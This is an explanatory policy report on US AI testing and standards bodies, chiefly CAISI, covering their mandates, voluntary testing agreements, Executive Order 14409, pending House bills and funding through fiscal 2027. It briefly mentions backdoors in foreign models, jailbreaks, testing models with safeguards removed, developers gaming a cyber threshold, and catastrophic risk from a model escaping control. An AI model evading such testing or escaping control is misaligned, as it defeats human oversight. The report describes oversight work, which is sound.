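# National AI standards bodies and foreign AI threat offices: their funding, mandates and powers

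## The bodies involved and how governments fund them

Since late 2023, several governments have set up small technical offices that test advanced AI systems and help write standards for them. Britain and the United States founded the first in November 2023, when Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, leaders agreed to form a network of these offices. Its members came from ten countries and the European Union, according to the Wikipedia article *Artificial intelligence safety institute*. Some governments have also told their diplomats, intelligence officers or trade officials to watch what foreign states do with AI. Here, "threat office" means any unit with that job.

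The American testing office is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and standards. Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. Neither office regulates companies or conducts espionage, though discussions of AI policy often confuse these roles.

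### Four different jobs

A technical standard is a common way of building, measuring or describing something, so that two laboratories mean the same thing by the same number. NIST works on standards across much of American industry. *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (James, 2026) describes its job as advancing measurement science, standards and technology. Companies are not legally required to follow voluntary standards.

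UK AISI tests AI models, which means running a model and recording what it does. Its staff need the model, computers and expertise, but they don't need legal power over the developer as long as it gives them access. They produce findings, which someone else has to act on.

A regulator can forbid, license or punish. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in the same department as NIST, runs US export controls, so a company needs the government's permission to sell a controlled chip abroad. According to the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* page, for example, the department let G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips. A testing body cannot grant or refuse such permission.

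Intelligence agencies find out what other states want to keep hidden. The Federal Bureau of Investigation is one of them. As James notes, it helps protect the country against hostile intelligence efforts, besides investigating federal crimes. A tester can establish whether a Chinese model that anyone can download will help write an attack program, but learning who in a foreign ministry plans to use the model, and against whom, takes informants and intercepted messages.

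CAISI works on standards and testing, and some of its analysis borders on intelligence work. The center's web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists tasks that include voluntary standards, unclassified evaluations, and assessments of "adversary" systems and possible backdoors in them. It lists the Intelligence Community (the US intelligence agencies) as a separate partner. Nothing in the list allows CAISI to license, fine or block anything.

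These bodies are most concerned with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A model that was at the frontier in 2024 is now well behind it. Many developers keep the trained parameters, or weights, of such models private and sell access over the internet. To test one before release, CAISI relies on a voluntary agreement in which the company grants access, since the law does not require it to.

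An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter, so a government can examine it without anyone else's cooperation. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on June 16, 2026, and CAISI has since assessed it.

An evaluation is a structured test with a set of tasks and a scoring method that let the tester compare models. It can measure ability, such as skill at finding software flaws, or behavior, such as whether a user can trick the model into doing something dangerous.

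### One center, three names

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced the conversion on June 3, 2025. In it, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The center remained part of NIST.

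On September 29, 2026, Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, throughout the executive branch. By the next day, the new term headed NIST's general page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017). The order also led to CAISI's third name. That autumn it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

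Trump's order tells US agencies to call AI "super intelligence", but the new term covers exactly what US law already defines as AI, and existing rules, contracts and grants keep the old wording (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until late November, to draft a new definition for Congress. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reported that some experts find the term more aspirational than accurate. In this field "superintelligence" usually means a system far beyond human ability, but a reader who sees "SI" in a federal document from late 2026 should take it to mean ordinary AI.

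This report uses "CAISI" for the center at every date because most of the relevant laws, budgets and test results use that name. Even the CAISSI web page lists a "CAISI Assessment" of GLM-5.2.

### Where a duty comes from

Neither name change required an act of Congress. A body's mandate, or set of tasks, can rest on several kinds of document that differ mainly in who can undo them.

A statute is the firmest basis for an agency's mandate, because only another law can change it. The section of the US Code on NIST's AI work, in govinfo's *Standards for artificial intelligence*, opens the agency's mission with "The Institute shall", which creates a duty. Further down, in FindLaw's *15 U.S.C. § 278h-1*, the director "may establish testbeds" for AI systems, a permission that a director can leave unused forever. The duty in this section falls on NIST as a whole. To give CAISI its own statutory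 duty, Congress would have to write the center into law, a step known as codification.

An executive order is a president's instruction to officials of the executive branch. Every order cites the president's authority for issuing it, as Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* notes, and that authority must come from the Constitution or a statute. Officials must obey the order, but the next president can revoke it. Joe Biden's main order on AI, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), lasted less than fifteen months. Trump revoked it in January 2025 and, MeriTalk reported, set up a process that same week to undo what agencies had done under it. He has since issued his own AI orders. One of them, Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, directs agencies to protect federal systems against AI-enabled risks and to work with companies on AI security, according to the Congressional Research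 Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

A ministerial statement is even easier to replace. CAISI's present task list comes from Lutnick's announcement. The center's current web page repeats the Commerce Department's list almost word for word, with "AI" changed to "SI". A later secretary could issue a different list in another press release.

Policy plans are weaker still, and people often mistake them for commands because a command may have produced them. In January 2025 Trump ordered senior officials to write an AI action plan within 180 days (Federal Register, 2025). If such a plan says an agency "should" evaluate foreign models, that is only a recommendation. The agency has to do the evaluation once someone with authority over it orders the work, and it needs funding to do so.

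Orders, statements and plans cannot supply that money. According to Saturno's *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (2023), an executive order does not even count as a valid authorization for spending under House of Representatives precedents unless it derives from a statute.

### How a US body gets its money

The Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only through an appropriation, a law that lets an agency spend. The yearly cycle starts with the president's budget request, which is due by the first Monday in February for the fiscal year that begins on October 1, though it sometimes comes late. Agencies then send Congress detailed justifications of their plans.

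The president's budget request is a starting point for negotiations with Congress. For fiscal 2027, Trump requested $853.9 million for NIST, less than half of the agency's $1,847.1 million for 2026. The House Appropriations Committee proposed $1,299.6 million. These figures come from Harvard's September 2026 bulletin *Congress Extends Government Funding Through December 11*. At that time, the Senate committee had not released a figure.

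An authorization is a law that establishes a program or permits spending on it, often up to a stated sum, but it does not itself provide the money. For example, the section on NIST's AI work authorized $64 million for fiscal 2021, rising each year to $93.7 million for 2025. Congress could still provide less, or nothing.

The separation between authorizing and appropriating comes from House and Senate rules, as Saturno explains, not from the Constitution. Congress can therefore fund a program whose authorization has expired, and the appropriation then serves as its own authorization. The yearly sums in the NIST section stop at 2025, but Congress still directed money to the agency's AI work in 2026.

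Congress appropriates money through twelve regular bills a year, one from each subcommittee of the appropriations committees. NIST's money is in the bill for commerce, justice and science. *The Appropriations Process* (Saturno and Lynch, 2022) explains that such a bill is divided into accounts, usually with one lump sum for each. NIST's account for scientific and technical research got $1,249.2 million for fiscal 2026. Once the bill is law, the agency may not exceed the sum or spend it on other purposes, and with narrow exceptions it may not refuse to spend it. A small center has no account of its own, so the statute need not mention it.

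The committees divide the lump sum in the report or explanatory statement that accompanies the bill. A Congressional Research Service note (2005) describes how these texts set aside parts of a lump sum for named programs. The statement for fiscal 2026, which Federal Budget IQ quotes, reserved "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement, and "up to" $10 million for expanding that work through CAISI. The $55 million is a minimum, but the $10 million is only a maximum, so an agency can comply with it while spending very little.

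Report language is not statute, but Saturno and Lynch observe that agencies tend to follow it because it shows what Congress intended and because the same committees will write next year's bill. Congress sometimes strengthens it by referring to it in the bill itself. The introduced text of the fiscal 2026 bill, as posted on the tracking site Bill Sponsor, gave the explanatory statement the same effect on the allocation of funds as a statement from a House–Senate conference committee. This gives the statement more weight than a suggestion but does not write each figure into the law.

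Congress rarely enacts all its regular appropriations bills before the fiscal year starts on October 1. Between fiscal 1977 and the date of Saturno and Lynch's guide, it did so only four times, most recently for fiscal 1997. The bill that covers NIST for fiscal 2026 became law on January 23, 2026, almost four months into the fiscal year.

A continuing resolution fills the gap, typically by funding agencies at the previous year's rate for the number of days it covers. Most such resolutions bar new programs, but Congress can write in exceptions, known as anomalies, for particular programs. It can also let a resolution run to the end of the fiscal year. The Congressional Research Service counts 16 measures since fiscal 1977 that did this for at least one of the regular appropriations bills.

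The resolution in force in early December 2026 holds spending at fiscal 2026 levels until December 11. It passed the Senate by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48. If it lapses and nothing replaces it, agencies without a regular appropriation must stop most of their operations.

These sums can differ widely. Suppose, for example, that Congress creates an Office of Model Measurement inside a larger agency and requires it by statute to test every frontier model.

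| Step | What happens | What the office can spend |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization | The law permits up to $100 million a year | $0 |
| President's request | The president asks for $40 million | $0 |
| Appropriation | The parent agency's account gets $1.2 billion, with no mention of the office | No fixed sum |
| Committee report | "Up to $10 million" of that account is for the office | At most $10 million, if the agency follows the report |
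| Continuing resolution, next fiscal year | Last year's rate, for the 72 days from October 1 to December 11 | About $2 million |

Congress could authorize $100 million for a testing office but appropriate only $10 million, leaving its director $10 million to hire with. The agency's leaders might find a little more within the same account, at the risk of annoying the appropriations committee. They could take money from an account meant for something else only if a law allowed the transfer. The office would still be legally required to test every frontier model, even without enough money to do so. Congress could stop the work by forbidding the agency to spend anything on it.

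## What the US AI standards center may and must do

No act of Congress requires CAISI to do anything, unlike the imaginary Office of Model Measurement, which had a legal duty but too little money to meet it. CAISI has some money and a list of tasks that the commerce secretary issued and could replace at any time. For nearly all of those tasks, it depends on voluntary help from companies or other agencies.

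### What changed in June 2025

Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, just before the center was founded as an institute. The Congressional Research Service associates that order with AI safety, which includes building human values into AI systems. It sees a shift since then toward AI security, which means protecting AI from outside threats such as cyberattacks. The institute stayed open after Trump revoked the order, and Lutnick converted it into the current center in June 2025.

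The institute never had the power to limit anyone, so although Lutnick promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", the practical change was in what the center studies. The Commerce Department told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", to assess adversaries' AI systems, and to oppose foreign regulation of American technology.

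Neither the 2025 announcement nor the center's current page defines "demonstrable". The word plainly covers the risk from a model that a tester has seen write working attack code. A director could also cite it to set aside dangers that researchers have only predicted. But "such as" leaves the list of risks open, so a director could probably study radiological weapons, for example, without a new instruction.

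### The six tasks

The tasks listed on the center's page are in effect instructions from the department to its own staff. NIST introduces them with "will", whereas a statute would normally use "shall". A company that thought CAISI was neglecting one of these tasks could complain to the secretary or to Congress, but it would have little basis for a lawsuit.

CAISI is to work with the rest of NIST on guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and to help industry develop voluntary standards. The 2025 list of its tasks named NIST's Information Technology Laboratory as a partner, while the current list mentions only "NIST staff". The work depends on companies sending engineers and on those engineers agreeing, and nobody has to follow the resulting guidelines or standards. A guideline can become binding later if a regulator copies it into a rule or a government buyer writes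 it into a contract, but CAISI doesn't decide whether that happens.

The center is also to sign voluntary agreements with AI developers and evaluators, and to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. The evaluations depend on the companies more than the center's other tasks do, since only a developer can provide a model it hasn't released, and it can refuse to do so.

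Two of CAISI's tasks concern foreign AI. The first is to compare the capabilities of American and adversary systems, track the adoption of foreign ones, and assess the state of international competition. The second is to look for security flaws and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems, including backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that a particular input triggers. CAISI can do much of this work on open-weight models without anyone's permission. Adoption is harder to study because CAISI can count public downloads but can't make banks or cloud companies disclose which models they run.

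Another of CAISI's tasks is to coordinate with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and the intelligence agencies. CAISI needs them for knowledge that a measurement agency lacks, such as what would actually help someone build a weapon. Nothing on the page entitles CAISI to their data or staff time, and all of them have more standing in Washington than a small center inside NIST.

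Finally, CAISI is to represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of US technology, and to work with NIST staff to "ensure U.S. dominance" of international AI standards. Foreign governments and standards organizations make their own decisions, so CAISI can only try to persuade them. Its duty to argue against regulation may also make foreign regulators slower to trust its measurements.

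### What the AI Action Plan adds

The White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on July 23, 2025, seven weeks after Lutnick's announcement. The plan names NIST in a large number of "recommended policy actions", according to the Commerce Department's *Artificial Intelligence* page. Several are for CAISI, and some repeat items on Lutnick's list, such as evaluating frontier models for national security risks and searching adversaries' systems for backdoors.

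The plan also recommends new tasks for CAISI. CAISI would study whether Chinese frontier models repeat the Communist Party's talking points or censor answers, and publish the results where appropriate. This would test political content, which the secretary's list covers only loosely under "malign foreign influence". The plan also recommends guidance to help federal agencies evaluate AI systems for their own purposes, and meetings at least twice a year where agencies and researchers compare their methods.

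These recommendations are not binding, but the plan has influenced CAISI's work because officials have treated it as a statement of what the president wants. When the center announced new testing agreements in May 2026, it said it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the secretary's directives and the plan (announcement reposted in OrangeSlices AI's *DOC NIST's CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*).

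### How the voluntary agreements work

CAISI has testing agreements with at least five developers. It announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. The older agreements remain in place, with new terms that fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described the May announcement as a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation ahead of guardrails.

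Under the 2024 agreements, the two companies gave the institute access to major new models before and after public release. The 2026 agreements likewise cover testing before release, assessments afterwards and joint research. By May the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models never released to the public, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*.

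Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with reduced or no safeguards, which are the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. Testers can then learn what the model could do for someone who had broken the safeguards or stolen the weights, whereas testing with safeguards on mostly shows how well the model refuses. An ordinary customer of a closed model can't test it without safeguards, so this access is probably the most valuable thing a developer gives CAISI.

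Some of this testing takes place in classified environments, as Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported, but the task list has CAISI lead only "unclassified evaluations". The coordination task may cover the classified testing, since it has CAISI conduct evaluations with the defense and intelligence agencies and doesn't limit them to unclassified work.

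CAISI cannot penalize a company that declines to sign an agreement. It can still buy access to a released model, or download the weights if they are public, but it then gets the model no earlier than the public does. A company that signs may still give CAISI less access or time than a thorough test needs. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2024 agreements left out some frontier developers and did not provide for public transparency about the testing.

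Companies have reasons to take part anyway. Many of them sell to the government, and *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that technology companies were proposing safety measures to the White House to keep receiving federal contracts. The administration has also required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. CAISI has no power to give such an order, but developers deciding whether to cooperate with it will consider what the rest of the government can do.

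### Executive Order 14409 assigns the center nothing

Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, set up a second channel for testing models before release. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), does not mention CAISI. It assigns the work on frontier models to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), acting for the Defense Department, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), acting for Homeland Security. They must consult several officials, including the commerce secretary, who acts through NIST's director. CAISI can contribute if the director asks it to.

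The order gave these agencies 60 days, until August 1, to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials, and the order doesn't name NIST's director among them.

In the same period, the agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners", whom the government and the developer choose together. These partners get the model early so they can use it to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The 30 days end when the partners get the model, which may be well before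 its public release.

Under the same section, none of this may be read as authorizing the government to require a license or clearance to release a model. The order also depends on agencies' existing appropriations and creates no right enforceable in court. The threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a model that was ordinary at hacking but dangerous in biology. CAISI would be more likely to catch such a model through its own agreements.

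The order has more legal force than CAISI's task list, but it assigns intelligence and security agencies to lead the US government's best-defined form of model testing. Although CAISI keeps its agreements and experience, officials have to ask the NSA whether a model has crossed the government's cyber threshold.

### The unpublished framework

The White House finalized the voluntary framework in August 2026. It had not released the text by September 10, CBS News (2026) reported. Outsiders can therefore describe the framework only from the order that called for it. They don't know where the threshold lies, what the testers do during the 30 days, or what role CAISI has, if any.

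The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. If the classified benchmark is badly designed, nobody outside the process has the access needed to notice. The analysis also finds no public criteria for trusted partners, even though early access to a powerful model is very valuable to a company.

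As a remedy, the analysis proposes bringing in assessors from federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, while leaving the final decision with the agencies. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners. An extra assessor would add time and cost, but the analysis describes this as manageable because these centers already have government contracts, secure facilities and technical staff.

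The case for publishing the partner criteria seems strong. Whether to publish the threshold is harder to decide, because a developer who knew the exact benchmark could train a model to score just below it. An outside assessor with a security clearance could check the benchmark without revealing it.

On September 29, Trump and six AI companies signed a further voluntary accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight, as outlined in Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The audits are to be independent, and Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reports that he has also announced a "Super Intelligence Force",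 a task force to coordinate federal AI policy. Several newer arrangements now cover the same subject as CAISI and, like CAISI, rest on presidential or departmental decisions.

### Three attempts to write the center into law

House members wrote three texts in 2026 that would write CAISI into law. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, wrote the *American Leadership in AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a package of many AI measures dated April. In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Two weeks later, Obernolte introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a much shorter bill about the center alone.

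| | Lieu's bill | Great American AI Act draft | AI Security and Innovation Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of the center | NIST's director or a designee | The commerce secretary's appointee | The commerce secretary's appointee |
| Model testing | Optional | Mandatory for US and foreign systems | Mandatory for frontier systems from the US and adversary countries |
| Special hiring | Two more years of NIST's existing authority | New authority with no cap | New authority for up to 15 experts |
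| Outside auditors | No role | Licenses and disciplines them | No role |
| Expires after | 6 years | 3 years | 5 years |
| Status | The House Science Committee advanced Obernolte's version of the center instead | Sponsors introduced the auditing part separately in July | The House Science Committee approved it on June 25 |

Lieu's bill would create the center but leave it largely free to choose its work. The center's activities "may include" evaluations, measurement research and support for other agencies. It would have only a few firm requirements, including researching AI risks over several timescales and assessing how AI could endanger economic or national security. The bill would also set up a consortium of companies, universities, federal laboratories and civil society groups to advise the center. It would restore "safety" to the center's purposes, alongside reliability and security,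 but would not require the center to test foreign models.

The AI Security and Innovation Act uses "shall" for most of the tasks it lists, which would make them mandatory. The director would have to evaluate and improve defenses against attacks such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards, and model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by questioning it. The director would also have to set up a process for voluntary agreements that covers both classified and unclassified testing. Within 180 days, the center would publish a definition of the "covered frontier systems" it must evaluate.

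That bill would also include the director in any interagency White House process on AI policy and let the director send assessments directly to the National Security Council. Because Executive Order 14409 does not require anyone to consult CAISI itself, these provisions could matter more to the center's influence than many of the technical duties.

The Great American AI Act draft gives the director 27 duties. They include testing, tools for labeling AI-generated content, a list of occupations that deserve priority in training, and ways to use AI against fraud. Some, such as holding twice-yearly meetings on evaluation methods, would turn recommendations in the AI Action Plan into law. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) traces the codification text to an older bipartisan measure, the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act. The director must assess systems from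 any "foreign competitor", a term that the section on the center doesn't define. The section does define "foreign adversary", but the duties never use that term.

The AI Security and Innovation Act would require the director to evaluate frontier models, but it would not require developers to provide them. A company could still withhold an unreleased model, and the director would have to evaluate whatever models were available. The bill expressly denies the director any regulatory, rulemaking or enforcement authority. Lieu's bill also rules out requiring any company to share data.

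All three texts also bar federal, state and local governments from using what a company shares with the center to regulate that company. This protection probably makes developers more willing to cooperate. But if CAISI found a serious danger in a model that a company had lent it, under the AI Security and Innovation Act it could not publish the company's information without consent, and a regulator could not use that information to act against the company.

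Only the Great American AI Act draft would oblige companies to give the center anything. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations if the developer and its affiliates together have more than $50 million in annual revenue. They would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over the model, to CAISI's director. Penalties for violations could reach $1 million a day.

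**Auditors.** The same draft would have CAISI license auditors, called independent verification organizations. A developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire one to check whether the company follows its published plan for managing catastrophic risk, and whether the plan is good enough. The auditor would then report to CAISI, according to the lawmakers' summary in Cybersecurity Dive.

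CAISI would set the auditors' qualifications and conflict-of-interest rules, review their reports, and suspend or revoke licenses. It could also refer a developer to the attorney general for enforcement. It is unclear how this fits with the ban on using shared information for regulation, since the ban would cover the audit reports.

The auditor's test is hard to apply. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, by helping with weapons, acting without supervision or escaping control. A company's precautions are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. No standard method exists for weighing a small chance of disaster against, say, faster drug discovery, so CAISI would have had to develop one or let each auditor choose its own.

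Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted that the White House has been skeptical of strict requirements on companies. In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the draft's auditing provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which no longer assigns that work to CAISI. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would license the auditors and receive incident reports, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), which lists no role for CAISI.

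The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* supports the separation, arguing that CAISI can supply measurement methods that government and industry both respect while other officials handle licensing and enforcement. A developer may be more willing to give a model without safeguards to a laboratory that can't punish it. But a licensing office also has to understand frontier models, and if it can't rely on CAISI's staff, it will have to compete with CAISI for the same scarce experts.

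**Hiring.** Technical experts are hard to recruit on ordinary federal terms. Both of Obernolte's texts would let the commerce secretary appoint technical staff outside the usual civil service rules and pay them up to the vice president's salary. NIST already has a similar authority, capped at 15 people. The Great American AI Act draft would remove that cap and the authority's expiry date, while Lieu's bill would only extend the authority from five years to seven.

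The AI Security and Innovation Act has its own cap of 15. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that at the committee's June meeting, Obernolte offered and then withdrew an amendment to remove the cap, conceding that nobody yet knew the right number. He also offered and withdrew an amendment to raise the bill's authorized funding.

**Prospects.** The committee voted unanimously for the AI Security and Innovation Act, the furthest advanced of the three bills. AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists five Republican and two Democratic cosponsors. The committee also approved separate bills on a national AI research resource, AI literacy in schools and the tracking of AI vulnerabilities, all subjects that Lieu's package includes. The FRONTIER Act is pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's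 *FRONTIER Act*.

Bills that don't become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. Even if the AI Security and Innovation Act passes, the section protecting the center would expire after five years, and the center would again depend on the commerce secretary unless Congress renewed the section. The bill would also give the center a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation, although a clause at the end of the committee's June 16 text still calls it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

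## What the US center has been paid

None of these bills would fund CAISI without a separate appropriation. The center received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A loan raised its resources to roughly $15 million a year in fiscal 2025 and 2026. The president has requested $27 million for fiscal 2027, but in early December 2026 the center was still funded at the fiscal 2026 rate.

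| Fiscal year | CAISI | NIST's laboratory programs | NIST as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $10 million | $857.2 million | $1,460.0 million |
| 2025 | $10 million, plus about $5 million borrowed | $857.2 million | $1,157.0 million |
| 2026 | Up to $10 million, plus about $5 million borrowed | $843.9 million | $1,847.1 million |
| 2027 (request) | $27 million | $729.2 million | $853.9 million |

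The figures for NIST come from its budget office, mostly from the March slides *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026).

NIST's total funding rises and falls sharply because of earmarks, sums that members of Congress direct to particular projects, many of them outside the agency. Earmarks came to $303.0 million in 2024, nothing in 2025, when a continuing resolution covered the whole year, and $663.2 million in 2026. CAISI's money comes from NIST's laboratory programs, which got slightly less in 2026 than in 2025 while NIST's total grew by $690 million. Congress rejected the administration's proposal to cut those programs much further, to $707.2 million.

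The center received $10 million a year for three years, a small cut after inflation. Over the same period, its testing agreements with developers rose from none to at least five.

### Why the $55 million is not CAISI's budget

NIST must spend at least $55 million on AI work in 2026, of which "up to" $10 million is for CAISI, according to the statement that Federal Budget IQ quotes. People sometimes mistake the $55 million for CAISI's own budget. NIST could spend less than $10 million on the center, or nothing, but the rest of the $55 million would have to go to other AI work, such as guidelines and benchmarks, which would therefore get at least $45 million.

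In an April letter to House appropriators, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 25 other organizations correctly described CAISI's money as part of NIST's: $55 million for NIST's AI work "with $10 million allocated" to CAISI. This still slightly overstates the center's position, because the amount isn't settled until NIST decides how to divide its account. Agencies covered by the 2026 law had to send Congress their spending plans within 45 days of its enactment.

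NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, the detailed case for the president's request, puts the agency's AI work at $56.0 million for 2026 and CAISI's existing base funding at $11 million, about a fifth of the total.

### The loan from the Technology Modernization Fund

The General Services Administration (GSA) manages the Technology Modernization Fund, a pool of federal money for agencies' technology projects. CAISI's loan from the fund is $10 million, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026. That averages $5 million a year, and adding the $10 million appropriation gives the usual estimate of $15 million.

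NIST's accounts only partly support this estimate. They list a $4.3 million transfer from GSA "for IT modernization" in fiscal 2025, probably the first installment, but none for fiscal 2026. The rest may have arrived after NIST prepared the figures, or on a different schedule, so the $15 million is best read as an average over the two years.

The money's stated purpose is IT modernization, which suits computers and testing software better than a permanent increase in staff. Agencies also generally have to repay the fund out of later budgets, although the fund can accept less than the full amount. If NIST had to repay all $10 million over five years, it would owe $2 million a year, a fifth of what CAISI now gets from Congress.

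Repayment may already worry some of the center's supporters. When the House Science Committee considered the AI Security and Innovation Act in June, Zoe Lofgren of California, its senior Democrat, offered an amendment on appropriations and "reimbursement of loans", according to the committee's record. She withdrew it. The record doesn't identify the loans, but she probably meant CAISI's.

### The 2027 request: $27 million or $28 million?

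NIST has published two totals for the increase it wants for CAISI. In June, slides by Gates and Szakal showed CAISI's funding growing "from $11.0 M to $28.0 M". The budget submission gives $27 million, as does the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank.

The submission's breakdown of the increase settles the matter. Funding for all of NIST's AI work would rise by $17.0 million, from $56.0 million to $73.0 million. Of this, $0.947 million would only cover rising costs in existing work, and the remaining $16.053 million would expand CAISI. Adding that to the center's base of $11 million gives $27 million. The slides' total seems to include the full $17.0 million instead. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a July hearing, gives the same breakdown and the same $27 million total.

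It is less clear why the base is $11 million when Congress set a ceiling of $10 million. NIST may have included the $0.947 million cost adjustment, which would bring the total to about $11 million.

### What the increase would buy

The request would add 34 positions. They include five AI research scientists, five scientists who specialize in evaluations, four research engineers and two senior specialists in offensive cyber operations. Only three are for administrative or technical support.

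NIST expects the 34 new positions to be vacant for about a quarter of the first year, so it budgets for 25 full-time equivalents, meaning 25 people's work for a full year. Salaries would cost $3.7 million in 2027 and $4.9 million for a full year with all 34 positions filled. The center would therefore need another $1.2 million the following year to keep the same staff.

The highest salary in the plan is $169,279. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the House Science Committee in July that people with the necessary skills could easily earn more in the private sector. He wants them to come to the government for "tours of duty". The special hiring authority in the pending bills would let the center pay some of them more, but then the same budget would cover fewer people.

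Pay and benefits account for only $5.1 million of the $16.1 million increase. Research and development contracts would take $3.0 million, services from outside the government $2.1 million, and equipment $1.8 million. The budget has no separate line for computing power, which model testing uses heavily, so its cost is presumably spread over several of these categories.

Of the increase, $11 million would go to rapid testing of American and foreign systems for capabilities, vulnerabilities and national security threats, which is close to what CAISI already does. This would be new money, on top of the center's existing base of $11 million. The other $5 million would pay for research and published evaluations, "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". This gives the center a more political purpose, and there is no agreed way to measure whether a model protects American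 values.

NIST offers one measure of success, the number of published testing and evaluation reports on frontier models:

| Fiscal year | With the increase | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 8 | 4 |
| 2028 | 10 | 4 |
| 2029 | 12 | 5 |
| 2030 | 12 | 5 |
| 2031 | 12 | 5 |

Judged only by the number of public reports, the first year's increase would buy four extra reports for $16 million, which looks expensive. But much of the center's work never becomes a public report, and a private warning to a developer about an unreleased model might matter more than another publication. Congress can count the reports, but it would learn little from the count about the quality or usefulness of the testing.

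### A larger center in a smaller agency

The president wants to more than double CAISI's budget while cutting NIST's by $993.2 million, or more than half. Two-thirds of that cut comes from leaving out the 2026 earmarks, which funded one-time projects. Another $175 million comes from ending federal support for the Hollings Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a network of centers that advise small and medium-sized manufacturers.

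Without earmarks, NIST's budget would fall by 28 percent, and its laboratory programs by 14 percent. AI is the only one of the research areas in the request that would grow:

| NIST program | 2026 | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | $56.0 million | $73.0 million |
| Quantum science | $90.0 million | $62.0 million |
| Biotechnology | $57.4 million | $38.0 million |
| Cybersecurity and privacy | $88.0 million | $85.0 million |
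| Core measurement work and services | $332.0 million | $284.7 million |

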